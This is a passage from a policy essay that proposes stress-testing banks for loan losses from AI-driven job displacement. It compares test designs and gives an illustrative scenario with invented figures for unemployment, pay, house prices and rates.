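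A test could also help banks and governments prepare. Suppose a bank has 100,000 struggling mortgage borrowers and 200 employees who can each renegotiate ten loans a week. It would need almost a year to reach everyone, and many would run out of savings first. If the bank learns about the staff shortage from a test, it can train more people or design a standard offer in advance. It can also estimate how much capital it would need to cover the losses it records when it lowers borrowers' payments.

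A stress test helps a bank prepare only if somebody acts on the results, which First Republic's directors failed to do in 2022. Before the test, supervisors would need to agree with each bank on what it will do if the results show a weakness.

### The case against, and the replies

Nobody has a reliable model of how AI job losses turn into loan losses. Even the size of the job losses is uncertain. Cecchetti and colleagues cite one estimate that AI could displace 20% of labor tasks in the United States and another that up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI. These figures measure different things, and neither is an estimate of layoffs.

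The uncertainty grows at each later step. The Fed's figures imply that the 32 banks hold about $1.5 trillion of first mortgages. Suppose people in exposed jobs owe a quarter of this. If 4% of these loans default and the banks lose 10% of each defaulted loan, the losses total $1.5 billion. If 17% default and the banks lose 35% of each, the losses total $22 billion, fifteen times as much.

Such a wide range can still be useful if both ends lead to the same decision. Both figures are small next to the banks' capital, and the higher one roughly equals what the Fed already projects for all first mortgages. A supervisor could conclude that these loans are unlikely to bring down the large banks by themselves, and spend more time on landlords, business borrowers and small banks.

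The results could also look more precise than they are, as the totals from the climate stress tests did. A supervisor could publish ranges and leave out the total, or publish the assumptions that change the result most. This would help, though some journalists would probably still calculate a total themselves.

The Fed's existing stress test may be severe enough. Share prices fall 1.5 times as far in its scenario as in Citrini's memo, and the banks still finish with plenty of capital. This result is a good argument against making every large bank hold more capital because of AI. We can infer much less from it about small banks in exposed cities, or about how losses would be divided among the large banks. A bank whose borrowers all depend on the same kind of work could fail even if losses across the system were smaller than in the Fed's scenario.

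AI stress tests fit the job of bank supervisors, who are supposed to find out whether borrowers will repay over the next few years. Some critics would say that forecasting the job market is not a supervisor's responsibility, and the Fed gave a similar reason when it left the central banks' climate group in 2025. But AI may affect repayment sooner than climate policy does. The objection is stronger if supervisors start recommending unemployment benefits or taxes on AI. They could avoid this by estimating losses with and without extra benefits, and leaving the decision to elected politicians.

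The Fed could also get help estimating the job losses. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, has appointed a task force to study how AI may affect the economy, according to Reuters. The task force could supply a range of paths for employment and pay, which would at least separate the economic assumptions from the judgment about individual banks.

Finally, a test could alarm lenders and homebuyers. But every year the Fed publishes a scenario in which share prices collapse, and investors don't take it as a forecast. Citrini's memo unsettled markets without official involvement, and a credible estimate might have calmed people. The risk that lenders will avoid borrowers in certain occupations is harder to dismiss and is a good reason to publish results for groups of banks or areas rather than for occupations.

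### Four ways to run it

Supervisors could add an AI scenario to the annual stress test, run a separate exploratory one, include funds and insurers in a system-wide exercise, or use a reverse stress test, which assumes a bank has failed and works backward to possible causes.

| Design | Who takes part | What it could find | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added annual scenario | Large banks | Whether each bank has enough capital | Results may affect required capital, though the loss estimates are unreliable |
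| Exploratory test | Any banks the supervisor chooses | Weak spots and missing data | Banks may put in less effort |
| System-wide exercise | Banks, insurers and funds | How one lender's response hurts the others | Slow and expensive |
| Reverse test | Any single bank | What would have to happen for the bank to fail | Doesn't show how likely that is |

The annual test has the advantage that banks take it seriously, because its results normally help determine how much capital they must hold. For the same reason, the Fed has to be careful about what it includes. In 2025 it proposed narrowing the ranges it can choose from for some variables, so that banks know better what to expect, and that autumn it put the 2026 scenarios out for public comment. A scenario in which wages and share prices move in opposite directions would fit poorly into this framework, and banks could reasonably object to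 having to hold more capital because of it.

An exploratory test can use more unusual scenarios. The Fed has run exploratory exercises alongside its annual test, including one in 2025 on trouble among nonbank lenders, without changing any bank's required capital. It could also invite a few regional banks that don't normally take part. With no capital at stake, a bank might reuse its recession models with few changes, as some did in the climate exercises, so supervisors would have to check the work closely.

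A system-wide exercise can reveal plans that would fail if several firms carried them out at once. Suppose three private credit funds each plan to meet withdrawals by selling $5 billion of software loans to insurers. Each plan looks reasonable on its own, but the insurers intend to buy only $6 billion in total. The central bank adds up the plans, finds that $9 billion of loans have no buyer, and asks the firms what they would do instead. The funds might then draw on their credit lines, which would shift the strain back to the banks.

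The Bank of England has more experience with such exercises than most authorities, though its current one is only its second. If it chose AI for its third, the exercise would need to cover households as well as markets, because a scenario based on share prices and trading agents would miss most of a displacement shock's effect on lenders.

A reverse test does not require a forecast. The local bank described earlier has $80 million of capital, a capital ratio of 11.6%, and $580 million of office and business loans. Suppose it earns $10 million a year before loan losses and recovers half of each defaulted loan. Its capital ratio would fall to 4.5% if it lost about $72 million on loans over two years. For that to happen, a quarter of its office and business loans would have to default.

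The managers then work out what could cause that. If 60% of these borrowers depend on local office employers, and no other borrowers default, about two in five of that group would have to default. This would be extraordinary if the employers cut a tenth of their staff, but less so if they closed their local offices. Even if the managers disagree about how likely closures are, they can see that the bank should find out when the employers' leases expire.

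A reverse test can produce far-fetched scenarios, because a determined analyst can find some way for almost any bank to fail. It also leaves out how banks affect each other. But a small bank can afford one, and British rules already require banks to run reverse tests of their own business plans.

An exploratory test seems the most sensible first step because so little is known about the likely losses. It would include some regional banks, and each participant would also run a reverse stress test. The exploratory data would make a later system-wide exercise more useful. Adding an AI scenario to the annual stress test makes sense only if different models begin to produce similar results.

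### An example scenario

All the numbers in the following scenario are invented for illustration. It assumes that a quarter of workers are in highly exposed occupations and earn 35% of all pay. Unemployment starts at 2.5% in these occupations and 5% in others. The unemployment figures are levels, and the rest are changes from the start.

| Variable | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
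| Unemployment, exposed occupations | 6% | 13% | 16% | Borrowers' current jobs and their partners' jobs |
| Unemployment, other occupations | 5.5% | 7% | 7% | The same, plus local employers' dependence on office workers' spending |
| Pay of people working in exposed occupations | −3% | −8% | −12% | Salary deposits, including pay after a job change |
| Pay in other occupations | 0% | 0% | 0% | Salary deposits |
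| House prices, exposed cities | −4% | −14% | −25% | Recent local sales and each borrower's remaining debt |
| House prices elsewhere | 0% | −3% | −6% | The same |
| Office values, exposed cities | −10% | −30% | −45% | Tenants' industries and the dates their leases and loans end |
| Share prices, whole market | +5% | +10% | +15% | Which corporate borrowers gain from AI |
| Share prices, software and outsourcing | −20% | −40% | −50% | Loan terms, and whether customers could use AI instead |
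| Short-term interest rate | 0 points | −1 point | −2 points | Dates when borrowers' and depositors' rates change |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | +0.5 points | 0 points | −0.5 points | Fixed-rate assets, hedges and uninsured deposits |
| Output | +1% | +2% | +3% | Spending by households, companies and government |

Year 3 conditions would last for another two years so that the test captures borrowers who first use up their savings. The long-term yield rises at the start because AI companies are still borrowing. That starting point is plausible, since the ECB reported in November that major central banks were raising interest rates to fight inflation and that investors expected further increases.

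This scenario is severe even though GDP never falls. National unemployment reaches about 9.3%, lower than in the Fed's test, but total pay falls by about 10% while output rises by 3%. If prices don't change, labor's share of income would drop from its recent 52.8% to about 46%, the level in Citrini's memo.

The results depend heavily on local detail. If exposed cities contain 30% of the country's housing by value, the national average price falls by about 12%. If a borrower then defaults on a loan of 80 against a home that was worth 100, and selling costs are 10%, the lender would lose less than 1% of the loan at the national average price but about 16% in the exposed cities. A test that used only the national average would show almost no danger from these mortgages.

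The Fed's scenario avoids that mistake by assuming a 30% fall everywhere, which is larger than the fall in the exposed cities in the example scenario. Its collateral assumption is therefore severe enough for most purposes. The example scenario adds information about who defaults, how long their incomes stay low, and what happens if interest rates don't fall quickly.

The most doubtful assumption is that output keeps growing. If the country's total pay falls by a tenth, workers will buy less, and output can keep growing only if AI companies and shareholders spend enough to make up for it. Supervisors should run a second version in which that spending falls short, with output down 4% and share prices down 40% by the third year. If a bank does much worse in the second version, its main problem is an ordinary recession, which the annual test probably covers. If it does badly in both, supervisors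 should look more closely at where its borrowers work.
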